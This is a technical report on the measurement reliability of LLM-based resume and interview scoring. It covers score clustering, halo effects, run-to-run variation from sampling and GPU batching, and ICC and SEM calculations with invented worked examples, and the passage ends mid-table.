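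Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured the preference directly by asking five small open models for random whole numbers in the range of a rating scale. An unbiased model would produce each number equally often. Llama and Prometheus favored the highest number, Gemma favored both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral tended to pick 1. These preferences changed with the range and when the prompt first described a scoring task, so a company would have to measure them for its own prompt.

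The researchers then adjusted each model's scores to cancel its preference. In some tasks this brought the scores closer to human scores, as expected if the preference had distorted them. When the models judged how similar two sentences are, the average rank correlation with human scores (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) rose from 0.62 to 0.72.

The adjustment made little difference when models rated how helpful a response was from 0 to 4. Four of the five models gave most responses a 3, though they hadn't favored 3 in the random test, so something else produced those ratings. Number preference can't be the whole explanation for the interview audit either, since its ratings were words. A model might favor a phrase in the same way, but the audit didn't test for that.

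### Leniency or caution

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. People tend to like encouragement, so this training could plausibly make a model less likely to give a harsh verdict. The ten scores of 9 and above fit this explanation, as do the 81 evaluations without a "Not Recommended".

The interview audit fits the leniency explanation less well than it first appears to, because "Leaning Hire" is the middle of the five options. None of the ten sample answers averaged a "Hire" from either the flagship or the lightweight models, even though thousands of people had endorsed the collection. If anything, those ratings look strict. A model that avoids both ends of the scale would produce the same pattern without being lenient.

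Research outside hiring gives this second explanation some support. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a paper on clinical scoring, cites several earlier studies in which model judges clustered their scores near the center. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested automated judges on traits of writing such as grammar and cohesion. Individual raters gave level 4 or 5 in 25.4% of their ratings, but none of the five judges built on a system called Jev gave those levels to more than 9.3% of the texts on any trait. In the helpfulness ratings that Asato and colleagues studied, the models also avoided the top of the scale, mostly giving a 3 when the correct score was most often a 4.

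The two explanations lead to different errors. A lenient model passes weak candidates, while a cautious one also makes the best candidates hard to tell from average ones, which is worse for an employer with two openings and several hundred applicants. Each explanation may be true of some models and prompts.

A researcher could test whether training is responsible by having the same model score the same resumes before and after it was trained on human feedback. None of the hiring experiments described here did this, so leniency from training is the least tested of the proposed causes.

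### Labels without definitions

The interview audit's prompt listed the five ratings without defining them. A human interviewer at a large company normally has a rubric that explains what separates "Leaning Hire" from "Hire". Without one, the model has to infer what each rating means, and a noncommittal rating is unlikely to be far wrong.

On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, Kim and colleagues defined only the top score, telling GPT-5-mini to give it to a fully correct or excellent response. On math problems, the share of scores more than ten points away from those on the 0–5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. "Fully correct" is easy to apply to a math problem, but "excellent" leaves the model to guess almost as much as the number did. Listing the permitted values (6.2, 6.3 and so on) helped less than defining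 the top one.

The definition also moved most of the scores from one value to another without spreading them out, and 95.4% of the math responses received the maximum. That was probably right, since most of those responses were correct. In a hiring screen, a clearer label can likewise make scores more accurate and still leave most candidates tied.

The experiment by Cao and colleagues is evidence that defining each score band is not enough to spread out the scores. Their interviewer had a written description for each band of the scale. A 7 or 8 was for correct but generic answers, and a 9 or 10 required technically flawless answers that covered subtleties a typical model would miss. The prompt also included a warning against rewarding fluent writing. All ten candidates still scored in the top band. A stronger model might have followed the descriptions better, which would be easy to test.

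### One candidate at a time

Cao and colleagues blame their scoring method. The interviewer judged each transcript without seeing the others, so its score could not reflect that a reasonable answer was the weakest of the ten. Many hiring products also judge candidates separately.

The researchers responded by showing the interviewer the transcripts side by side, a remedy that needs its own evaluation. It is hard to tell from this change why the scores had clustered, because the new prompt also told the interviewer to give different scores to candidates whose answers differed in quality. That instruction alone might have spread the scores.

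Scores do not always collapse when a model rates candidates separately. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used data from Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. The study built 10,800 profiles of software developers by varying skills, years of experience, daily rates, reputations and other features, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the 172,800 pairs one at a time on a ten-point scale. The scores ran from 3 to 9, with an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.3.

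The profiles differed widely, unlike the material in the interview audit. A developer with one year of experience lost 2.25 points on a project that required five years. One with no track record on the platform lost 1.2, and one with the wrong technical skills lost 0.7. The model still never used the top or bottom of the scale. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the missing low scores to the profiles, which were all at least minimally relevant, and the missing 10s to the model's cautious scoring.

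Smaller differences barely changed the score. Nine years of experience instead of the required five added only 0.07 points, and experience in the client's industry added 0.05. An employer whose applicants all meet the requirements and differ mainly in extras like these would see a list of nearly equal scores. That is a fault if, for example, four more years of experience make someone much better at the work. Otherwise the near-tie is correct, and the employer needs other evidence to choose between the candidates.

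## Identical sub-ratings across candidates and criteria

Sub-ratings can bunch together just as overall scores do. The invented ratings below use a scale from 0 to 5. Every applicant for the backend job gets a 4 for testing, so testing is a constant criterion. Carla gets a 4 on every criterion, so she has a flat profile.

| Candidate | REST APIs | SQL | Testing | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
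| Bruno | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dmitri | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Either pattern can be correct. All four people may test their code equally well, and Carla may be equally good at everything. When a constant criterion is wrong, the likely cause is an instruction that doesn't describe how candidates differ. When a flat profile is wrong, the model has probably based every rating on one general impression.

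### The HackerRank test

In June 2026, Kinsky ran HackerRank's open-source resume scorer on his own resume. The tool gives up to 35 points for open-source contributions, 30 for personal projects, 25 for work experience and 10 for technical skills. It can also deduct points, or add up to 20 bonus points for things like a technical blog or time at a startup. The model grades all the categories at once.

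The first working run returned a 90. Kinsky deleted leftover debugging lines, ran the tool again and got a 74. He then ran it 100 times on the same resume, and the totals ranged from 66 to 99. An employer with a cutoff of 85 would have turned him down 65% of the time.

The skills score was 8 out of 10 in 98 of the 100 runs, and the experience score stayed close to 22 or 23 out of 25. The open-source and project scores varied much more widely. In some runs the model described the candidate's projects as lacking architectural complexity, and in others as showing real-world deployment.

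Those runs used the tool's default model, gemma3:4b, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Kinsky therefore repeated the test 50 times with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a model that Google hosts. Most totals fell between 48 and 64, and the open-source score became more stable, but the projects score still varied. The experience score was 25 out of 25 in every run. He then tried an old resume with a single internship, and it also scored 25 out of 25 for experience.

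The prompt has only two lines on experience, one instructing the model to look for "real-world, internship, or production experience" and the other to give extra points to founders and early startup engineers. Neither line defines the difference between a 15 and a 25. Since internships count, a model that gives full marks for one internship is arguably following its instructions. But the wording can't be the whole cause, because the smaller model had the same two lines and usually gave 22 or 23.

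The template also listed the job as "Software Intern", which would make full marks for one internship more reasonable. After a reader pointed this out, Kinsky changed the job to senior software engineer and got identical results.

Kinsky adds that a principal engineer with a decade of experience also gets 25, but the post describes tests of only two resumes, both his own. The claim is plausible, and anyone could check it by scoring twenty resumes from people ranging from interns to principal engineers.

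HackerRank's chief technology officer, who wrote the tool, replied on the forum Hacker News that the company's customers don't use it (sp2hari, 2026). HackerRank built it to decide which of 50,000 to 60,000 intern applications a year to read first. It scored them with a top Gemini model and kept the cutoff as low as 10 or 20 because the scores varied. Kinsky's test is therefore evidence about the published code with cheap models, not about how HackerRank treated its own applicants. An employer that downloads the code and keeps the defaults would have the problems that Kinsky found.

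The skills score was 8 out of 10 in 98 runs on one resume, which shows that the rating is repeatable. If other applicants get a 3 or a 10, it also distinguishes between candidates. The experience score was steady too, but it seems to be constant across candidates, because a much thinner resume got the same value.

In *The HackerRank Open-Source ATS Didn't Have a Bug*, Sullivan, who runs assessment products at Workera, a company that sells skills tests, correctly argues that a constant experience score carries no information. But Sullivan goes too far in concluding that the total score has no reliability. With only one resume, the stable scores can't vary, so the formula would give a reliability of zero even if the total moved by a single point.

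### Stated and actual weights

Experience makes up a quarter of HackerRank's basic score. If every candidate gets 25 points for it, their ranking depends only on the other criteria.

Suppose Bruno has ten years of production work and little public code, while Elin has one internship and several open-source projects. The table gives invented scores for them, first with experience judged properly and then with both given 25 points for experience.

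| Candidate | Open source (35) | Projects (30) | Experience (25) | Skills (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno, experience judged | 10 | 15 | 24 | 9 | 58 |
| Elin, experience judged | 18 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 54 |
| Bruno, experience constant | 10 | 15 | 25 | 9 | 59 |
| Elin, experience constant | 18 | 20 | 25 | 8 | 71 |

Bruno goes from 4 points ahead to 12 points behind. When everyone has the same experience score, only 75 points can separate two candidates. Open source and personal projects make up 65 of those points, so their effective weight rises from the stated 65% to 87%. If everyone also had the same skills score, these projects would account for the entire difference between candidates.

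A criterion on which every candidate gets the same score still matters when the cutoff is fixed. If everyone gets 25 out of 25 on one criterion and the cutoff is 60, a candidate needs only 35 of the other 75 points to pass.

The actual weight of a criterion depends on how much its ratings vary and how they move with the total:

actual weight = covariance of the sub-rating with the composite ÷ variance of the composite

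Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. A constant has a covariance of zero with everything, so its actual weight is zero. If the sub-ratings are unrelated to one another, each one's actual weight is its share of the total variance. Suppose HackerRank's scores had standard deviations of 9 points for open source, 6 for projects, 0 for experience and 2 for skills. The variances would be 81, 36, 0 and 4, which add up to 121. Open source would have an actual weight of 67%, projects 30%, experience 0% and skills 3%.

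These shares include noise. When a project score changes from run to run, that variation increases its influence on the ranking, although an employer would want an unreliable score to count less.

An employer can restore the stated weights by dividing each sub-rating by its standard deviation before adding them up. This is impossible for a criterion on which every candidate gets the same rating, because the standard deviation is zero. If the ratings are nearly constant, it inflates tiny differences, so a single 7 among a hundred 8s would count as a large gap in skill. It is better to get the model to distinguish between candidates on that criterion.

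Including example resumes in the prompt may spread the scores out. In *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B rated Japanese graduates' resumes from 0 to 10 on content, structure and language. With written criteria but no examples, most of its content scores fell between 7 and 9. When the prompt also included three example resumes with ratings from OpenAI's o3, more of the content scores were 6 or lower, and agreement with o3 on which resumes were good rose from 67% to 72%. This gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the paper reports the best of many prompt settings. No recruiter rated the resumes, so the gain shows only that Qwen's ratings moved closer to another model's.

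In that experiment the model also gave an overall verdict and was instructed not to use a fixed formula. Employ's Talent Fit also decides without a formula. Nobody sets the weights, but a researcher can estimate them by regression, which finds the weighted sum of the sub-ratings that best predicts the verdict. If that sum still predicts poorly, the sub-ratings don't explain the verdict.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) introduced this check in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* for models that judge chatbot answers. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adopts it and reports that the sub-ratings explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The regressions allowed for interactions between criteria, so a more complicated formula probably wouldn't raise the second figure much. If a hiring model behaved like DeepSeek-R1-32B,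 a recruiter who showed a rejected candidate the sub-ratings would be explaining almost none of the decision.

### One impression behind every rating

If a candidate has a flat profile, the weights don't affect their overall score. Carla's weighted average is 4 whether SQL counts for 10% of it or 90%. If every applicant had a flat profile, changing the weights would not change the order of the list.

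When a candidate's sub-ratings are identical, the usually suspected cause is the halo effect, in which a general impression of the candidate pulls the ratings towards one another. An interviewer who likes someone's manner may also rate their technical knowledge higher. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research on the effect in human raters going back to 1920. The effect can also arise when a language model writes all the sub-ratings in one reply, because it generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. A 4 for REST APIs can then make a 4 for SQL more likely.

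Sub-ratings are often highly correlated in automated interview scoring. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, an LLM scored written answers from 117 people for collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, and the scores were "substantially intercorrelated". *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* reports an average correlation of 0.58 between different competencies, not much lower than the 0.66 correlation between two measures of the same competency. An employer could therefore use a leadership score from such a system to predict communication nearly as well as leadership.

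None of this proves a halo effect, because people who communicate well may also lead and collaborate well. The same doubt applies to Feuer and colleagues' finding that most of the criteria they examined had correlations above 0.93, since a good chatbot answer is often good in several ways. Still, with correlations that high, the separate criteria add very little information.

Halo can also make a screen look more reliable than it is. A common measure of internal consistency, the standardized form of Cronbach's alpha, depends only on the number of criteria and the average correlation between them. For four criteria with an average correlation of *r*, it is:

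alpha = 4*r* ÷ (1 + 3*r*)

A correlation of 0.5 between ratings gives an alpha of 0.80, and 0.93 gives 0.98. If the model copied its first rating three times, alpha would be a perfect 1. Zhu found a milder version of this effect in the checklist experiment. Randomly scattered errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the model's errors tended to cluster within the same answers and questions, which kept it at 0.52.

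### Separating halo from real ability

To estimate halo, a researcher has to remove the correlation that real ability would produce. The usual method has three steps.

1. Several raters score the same candidates on the same criteria. A statistical model uses all the scores to estimate how good each candidate is overall, how severe each rater is and how hard each criterion is.
2. For each score, the researcher subtracts what the statistical model predicts from what the rater gave. The difference is the residual.
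3. For each rater, the researcher correlates the residuals on one criterion with those on another, then averages over all pairs of criteria.

If the predictions for Bruno are 3.4 on SQL and 3.1 on testing, and a rater gives him a 4 on both, the residuals are +0.6 and +0.9. If the predictions for Elin are 2.5 and 2.2, and the same rater gives her a 2 and a 1, the residuals are −0.5 and −1.2. If this pattern holds over many candidates, the rater's residuals on SQL and testing rise and fall together, which is the sign of halo. Without halo, the average correlation between residuals would be near zero.

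This method can't detect errors that all raters share. If every rater overrates candidates who write fluently, the statistical model will score those candidates higher overall, and the error won't appear in any rater's residuals. This is a concern with language models because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that automated judges often make the same mistakes.

### Halo in essay scoring

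Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used this method on twelve models that scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam, on five criteria. The average residual correlation was 0.26, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli had pre-registered the study, which means fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. (Most of it concerns severity and repeated scoring.)

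Following the registered plan, Sunkavalli first compared these figures with those of trained people who had scored two sets of English essays. The human raters' residual correlations were close to zero on one set and 0.26 on the other. The models seemed to show at least as much halo as people, although the essays, languages and criteria differed between the two groups. Sunkavalli then had eleven of the models score the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and analyzed all the scores together.

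| English essay set | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained raters, and calls the question unresolved. The check was not in the registered plan.

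The table is also weak evidence that the models show less halo than people, because the joint analysis may have inflated the human raters' figures. Those figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analyzed the human raters separately, and between 0.36 and 0.59 in the joint analysis. With eleven models and two people, the joint estimate of an essay's quality may mostly reflect the models' ratings. A person whose ratings of an essay consistently differed from the models' would then appear to have a halo.

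### A separate call for each criterion

If part of the halo comes from writing all the ratings in one reply, asking for each rating in a separate call should reduce the halo. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 of the Portuguese essays with six cheap models, which took 3,750 calls. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell in five of the six models. This test was also not in the registered plan, but the change is large and in the direction the explanation predicts.

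Stronger models may have less to gain from rating each criterion in a separate call. With all five criteria in one call, the Claude Sonnet and Opus models had residual correlations between 0.15 and 0.22, already close to what the cheap models reached with separate calls. Separate calls also can't remove halo entirely, because the model still reads the whole essay before rating its grammar.

Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three LLM judges on nine sets of human-rated material, including essays and chatbot replies, scoring the criteria both in separate calls and together in one call. The choice changed individual results but none of the main conclusions, and the judges shared errors either way. The case for separate calls is therefore strongest when an employer wants to use the sub-ratings themselves, for instance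 to choose interview questions.

Scoring five criteria separately takes five calls instead of one, but the same paper reports that the cost rises far less than the number of calls. Workday's HiredScore already checks each qualification separately.

### From essays to candidates

The method can be applied to hiring with little change. An employer could have several models and a few recruiters rate the same resumes on the same criteria, compute the residual correlations, and compare rating all the criteria in one call with rating each in a separate call. The effect would probably go in the same direction, since a model that rates a resume in one reply also writes each rating after the earlier ones.

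The effect probably differs in size between essays and resumes. In an essay, the same sentences are evidence of grammar, structure and argument. On a resume, SQL and testing may appear in different lines, which gives the model a better chance of judging them separately. But a famous employer or university at the top of the page could raise every rating. An overall impression of the candidate can also influence a rating for "communicates well" much more than one for "lists Docker", which leaves very little room for judgment.

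Sunkavalli also limited replies to 100 tokens, too few for the models to explain a rating before giving it. Ema's scorer has to justify each rating in a sentence or two, and nobody has measured whether that strengthens or weakens the halo. The human comparison transfers least well, because trained essay raters share a scoring guide and many recruiters don't.

An employer can test for halo more directly by deleting Bruno's testing experience from his resume and leaving the rest alone. His testing rating should fall and his SQL rating should stay the same. Each version needs several runs, since Kinsky's project score changed without any edit. If the average SQL rating falls when one call produces all the ratings, but not when each rating has its own call, the halo comes from rating everything in one call.

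## Scoring the same candidate twice

The same Kinsky resume received totals from 66 to 99 across runs. This kind of variation comes partly from the random way a model picks its words. It can also come from rounding in the hardware, which affects scores even at the least random setting, and from the steps that prepare a resume before the model rates it.

### Random sampling

Software can draw a score at random, using the model's probabilities, instead of always printing the most likely one. In the earlier invented example, Asha had a 50% chance of a 3, 38% of a 4, 10% of a 5 and 2% of a 2. If the software draws her score this way, two runs will agree only about 40% of the time.

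A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, Asha's chance of a 3 rises to 56% and her chance of a 5 falls to 6%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely score, which is called greedy decoding.

When the model explains its rating before giving it, the software also samples the words of the explanation, so a run that happens to start with a criticism can end in a lower score.

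Sunkavalli had models score the same essays repeatedly at temperatures of 0.7 and 0 to measure how much of the variance between repeats came from sampling. Sampling accounted for 38% to 100% of it, depending on the model. Only one model gave fully repeatable scores at temperature 0.

Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes those draws repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, explains that this has no effect on numerical variation, which needs a different remedy.

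### Numerical effects at temperature 0

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. A language model does a huge number of these additions for each token.

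*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish is rarely why a model's output varies, though this explanation is widely repeated. The company repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last digit.

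A server processes requests together in groups called batches. The software adds numbers in a different order for a batch of two than for a batch of thirty, because the fastest order depends on the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change a candidate's score.

Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, calculations of this kind took 42 seconds instead of 26.

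*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models and twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, and found that the type and number of GPUs also affect a model's output. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of the usual 16 removed nearly all the variation.

Rounding can change which token a model picks only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested this on a very small Qwen model. At 32,640 points in a text, they compared the model's most likely next token when the text was processed alone and when it was processed in a batch of 32. The token changed at 62 points, and at each of them the most likely token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed.

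In the earlier example, Bruno had a 50% chance of a 4 and a 48% chance of a 3, which is close enough for rounding to matter. Even at temperature 0, he could get a 4 on one run and a 3 on another. Asha, whose top two scores had probabilities of 50% and 38%, would probably keep her 3. Her score would be less stable with bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format in which the disturbances were eight times as large. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a similar pattern across several models and GPUs. Numerical effects barely moved probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8.

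Changes at 62 of 32,640 token positions amount to a rate of 0.19% per token. At that rate, about 40% of 200-word explanations would contain at least one changed token, though most such changes would probably not affect the rating.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that texts of exactly 512 tokens gave identical results at all three batch sizes they tried, while texts of 384 tokens did not. A vendor that tests only one resume may therefore see perfect agreement and miss that scores would vary for resumes of other lengths.

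### Variation before the rating step

When a model first turns the resume into a structured record, as at HackerRank and HireVue, it may record "SQL" as a skill in one run and leave it out in the next. The score can then change even if the rating step is perfectly repeatable.

The criteria can vary as well. Talenteria used to apply broad default criteria, such as skills and education, and now extracts specific ones from each job description. If a model does this separately for every listing, two identical listings could get different criteria.

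A resume's file format may also change its score. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) tested two products that predict job applicants' personalities, Humantic AI and Crystal. Crystal often gave different scores to the PDF and plain-text versions of the same resume. The audit is too old to show how often current LLM screens have this problem, but an employer can repeat the test in a few minutes.

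An employer can find out which step causes the variation by scoring one saved record 20 times and then running the whole process 20 times from the original file. If the variance is 27 for the saved record and 36 for the whole process, the steps before scoring add about 9.

### Privacy International's repeated submissions

Besides Talenteria, Privacy International tested a second recruitment platform, Manatal. On each, the group posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One staff member used the same CV to apply to all the legal listings, and another did the same for the technologist listings.

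| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer CV | 5.5 of 10 | 7.23 of 10 |
| Talenteria, technologist CV | 1.9 of 10 | 3.3 of 10 |
| Talenteria, legal officer interview | 4.9 of 10 | 6.0 of 10 |
| Manatal, technologist CV written by ChatGPT | 55% | 78% |

Talenteria's scores also varied when all ten copies of a CV went to a single listing, so differences between listings can't fully explain the variation.

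How much score variation affects a candidate depends on the cutoff. In a second round, with the cutoff at 6, two of the legal officer applications scored too low and the rest passed. Every technologist application scored far below 6, so the variation in those scores did not change the result.

How consistently a platform scored one CV was a poor guide to how consistently it scored another. On Manatal, the technologist's own CV scored 28% in eight of ten submissions, while the version that ChatGPT wrote for the same person produced the gap of 23 percentage points. On Talenteria, ChatGPT's technologist CV scored 4.57 every time except once, when it scored 4.4.

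The interview result is weaker evidence than the CV results. The candidates read the same scripted answers in each session, but Privacy International notes that the interview software generated different follow-up questions, which the candidates answered with one stock sentence. The software also sometimes repeated a question or fell silent, so part of the 1.1-point range may reflect real differences between the sessions.

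Talenteria replied that some of the results may not apply to its current product, which uses newer models and different scoring logic. It acknowledged that AI evaluation may involve "some variability" and pointed out that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. But it gave no repeat-test results for the new version, so it isn't clear whether the scores have become more stable. Manatal didn't respond.

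### The intraclass correlation and the standard error of measurement

A range of 1.73 points for one CV would matter little if other applicants' scores ran from 1 to 10, and a great deal if they ran from 5 to 7. The intraclass correlation (ICC) puts the two kinds of variation into one number:

ICC = variance between candidates ÷ (variance between candidates + variance between runs + remaining error variance)

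The "variance between runs" measures shifts that affect every candidate. If everyone scores five points lower on Tuesday than on Monday, the ranking stays the same, but a fixed cutoff rejects more people. The shift also lowers the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This version of the ICC, called ICC(2,1), describes the reliability of a single score.

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to audit chatbots as resume screeners. Webster follows the convention that an ICC below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 is good, and above 0.90 is excellent.

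The standard error of measurement (SEM) expresses the error in points on the rating scale:

SEM = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − ICC)

An employer needs both the reliability and the standard error of measurement (SEM), as the two invented screens from the start of the report show. Both screens have an SEM of 4 points, but the spread screen's scores have a standard deviation of 14.7 and a reliability of 0.93, while the bunched screen's scores have a standard deviation of 4.9 and a reliability of 0.33.

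Webster submitted resumes for three jobs to 13 versions of popular chatbots, three times each. Ten of the 13 had an ICC of at least 0.75. The fast version of Grok had an ICC of 0.083, although its scores for an identical resume hardly changed. It gave nearly everyone a high score, including candidates from the wrong field, so even these small changes were large compared with the differences between resumes. "Undiscriminating" fits the data better than "unstable", Webster's description of this model.

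The slow version of Gemini showed the opposite pattern. Its scores for the weakest resume had a standard deviation of 29.5% of their average, the largest in the audit, yet its ICC was above 0.90, probably because its scores for the three kinds of resume were far apart. The percentage can also exaggerate the variation when the average is low, since 29.5% of an average of 20 would be only about 6 points.

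### Agreement and reliability in the interview audit

The same contrast appears in *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, where the ICCs of nine models ranged from 0.160 to 0.852. The paper's text reports only one model above 0.75, but its table lists three: GPT-5.4-pro at 0.852, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.756 and GPT-5.4 at 0.753. The last two are so close to 0.75 that another ten answers could easily have put them below it.

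The table below compares the ICC with two other figures for five of the models. "Full agreement" is the share of repeated groups in which every rating was the same, shown as a range from the model's worst run to its best. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the model's average ratings for the ten answers.

| Model | Full agreement | Spread | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-pro | 80% | 0.44 | 0.852 |
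| GPT-5.4 | 80–100% | 0.23 | 0.753 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 0.68 | 0.734 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60–80% | 0.13 | 0.342 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10–50% | 0.26 | 0.160 |

GPT-5.4-mini gave the same answer the same rating across runs far more often than Gemini 3 Flash did, but its intraclass correlation (ICC) was less than half as high. It rated almost every answer "Leaning Hire", so its ratings barely differed between runs or between answers.

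A rough calculation shows the effect. In their worst runs, repeated ratings of the same answer had a typical standard deviation of 0.147 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.369 for Gemini 3 Flash. Squaring these figures and the spreads gives the variances:

GPT-5.4-mini: 0.017 ÷ (0.017 + 0.022) = 0.44

Gemini 3 Flash: 0.462 ÷ (0.462 + 0.136) = 0.77

Both results are slightly higher than the published ICCs, but the models rank in the same order. Gemini 3 Flash had about six times as much error variance as the other model, but it still had the higher ICC because its ratings varied much more across the ten answers.

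Full agreement is also a strict test, because one odd rating fails the whole group. A model that gives its usual rating 95% of the time will produce ten identical ratings only about 60% of the time. Any two of Gemini 3 Flash's ratings can therefore match more often than its 20% rate of full agreement suggests.

Each of the ten answers responded to a different question, which can raise the ICCs. If a model always scores answers to "Tell me about yourself" low, the ICC counts that as a repeatable difference between answers. In a real screen, everyone may answer the same questions, and that difference would disappear. An ICC of 0.85 here therefore doesn't guarantee a similar figure for candidates competing for one job.

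The models ran at temperature 0, or at the lowest setting available, and their ratings still varied. The audit therefore confirms that this setting doesn't guarantee repeatable ratings in hosted models, but it can't show how much of the variation came from rounding.

### A candidate just below the cutoff

Suppose Dmitri's stable score is 83, the cutoff is 85, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6. He passes if the error raises his score by at least 2 points, which is a third of a standard deviation. The chance of that is about 37%. A candidate with a stable score of 87 has the same chance of failing.

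Resubmitting helps Dmitri if the employer accepts any passing score. His chance of passing at least once is about 60% with two independent attempts and 75% with three. A stronger candidate who follows the rules and applies once could lose to him.

Averaging several ratings reduces the error. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is that of a single rating divided by the square root of the number of ratings.

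| Ratings averaged | Standard deviation of error | Chance that Dmitri passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 37% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 9 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 25 | 1.2 | 5% |

Each additional rating reduces the error by less, since halving it takes four times as many ratings. A candidate whose stable score is exactly 85, the cutoff, has a 50% chance of passing however many ratings the employer averages.

Rating each of 200 applicants nine times would take 1,800 calls. An employer could avoid most of those calls by rerunning only the applications near the cutoff. With an error of 6 points, an applicant who scores 60 is very unlikely to be someone who should pass.

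### What averaging can't fix

Averaging reduces only errors that differ between ratings. If a model returns the same score nine times at temperature 0, the average is that score, and the eight extra ratings add cost but no information. Sampling the ratings at a higher temperature, or averaging the possible scores weighted by the model's probabilities, would give more information about how the model rates the candidate.

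Rating a saved record repeatedly causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, the rating step had a variance of 27 and the preparation steps had 9. Nine ratings of one saved record reduce the 27 to 3 but don't change the 9, so the total is 12. Dmitri's chance of passing then falls only to about 28%, rather than the 16% the employer would get by rerunning the extraction for each rating.

Sunkavalli gives the reliability of an average as:

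reliability of *k* ratings = variance of stable scores ÷ (variance of stable scores + error variance ÷ *k*)

By this formula, GPT-5.4-mini would need six ratings per answer to raise its ICC in the interview audit from 0.342 to 0.75, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would need sixteen. Single ratings from the essay models were much more reliable, partly because the essays differed considerably in quality. At a temperature of 0.7, nine of the twelve models reached a reliability of 0.80 with one rating, and the other three needed two.

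The models' scores were still often wrong. Sunkavalli compared their typical error on four sets of English essays with the typical difference between two trained people scoring the same essays. Even after averaging three ratings, the best model was less accurate than a second person on three of the four sets.

| Essay set | Best model's typical error | Difference between two people |
|---|---|---|
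| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

On the Portuguese essays, variation between repeated ratings made up only 7.8% of the total variance in scores. Another 14.3% came from models consistently rating particular essays higher or lower than the other models did. More ratings from the same model can reduce only the first of these.

Resume screens probably have the same limitation, because a model that undervalues a certain kind of resume will do so on every run. Suppose Dmitri deserves a 90, but the model scores him 7 points too low because his resume is short. His stable score is 83, so the model wrongly rejects him 63% of the time with a single rating and 84% of the time with an average of nine.

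## Differences between models and model versions

Averaging a model's repeated ratings of a resume gives a result closer to that model's stable score, but another model's stable score for the same resume may differ. One reason is severity, a rater's constant tendency to score lower or higher than others. Models can also disagree about which candidates are better. An employer can correct a difference in severity fairly easily, but not a difference in ranking.

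### Same ranking, different pass rates

Suppose Model B always gives 10 points less than Model A, and the cutoff is 70.

| Candidate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | 92 | 82 |
| Bruno | 79 | 69 |
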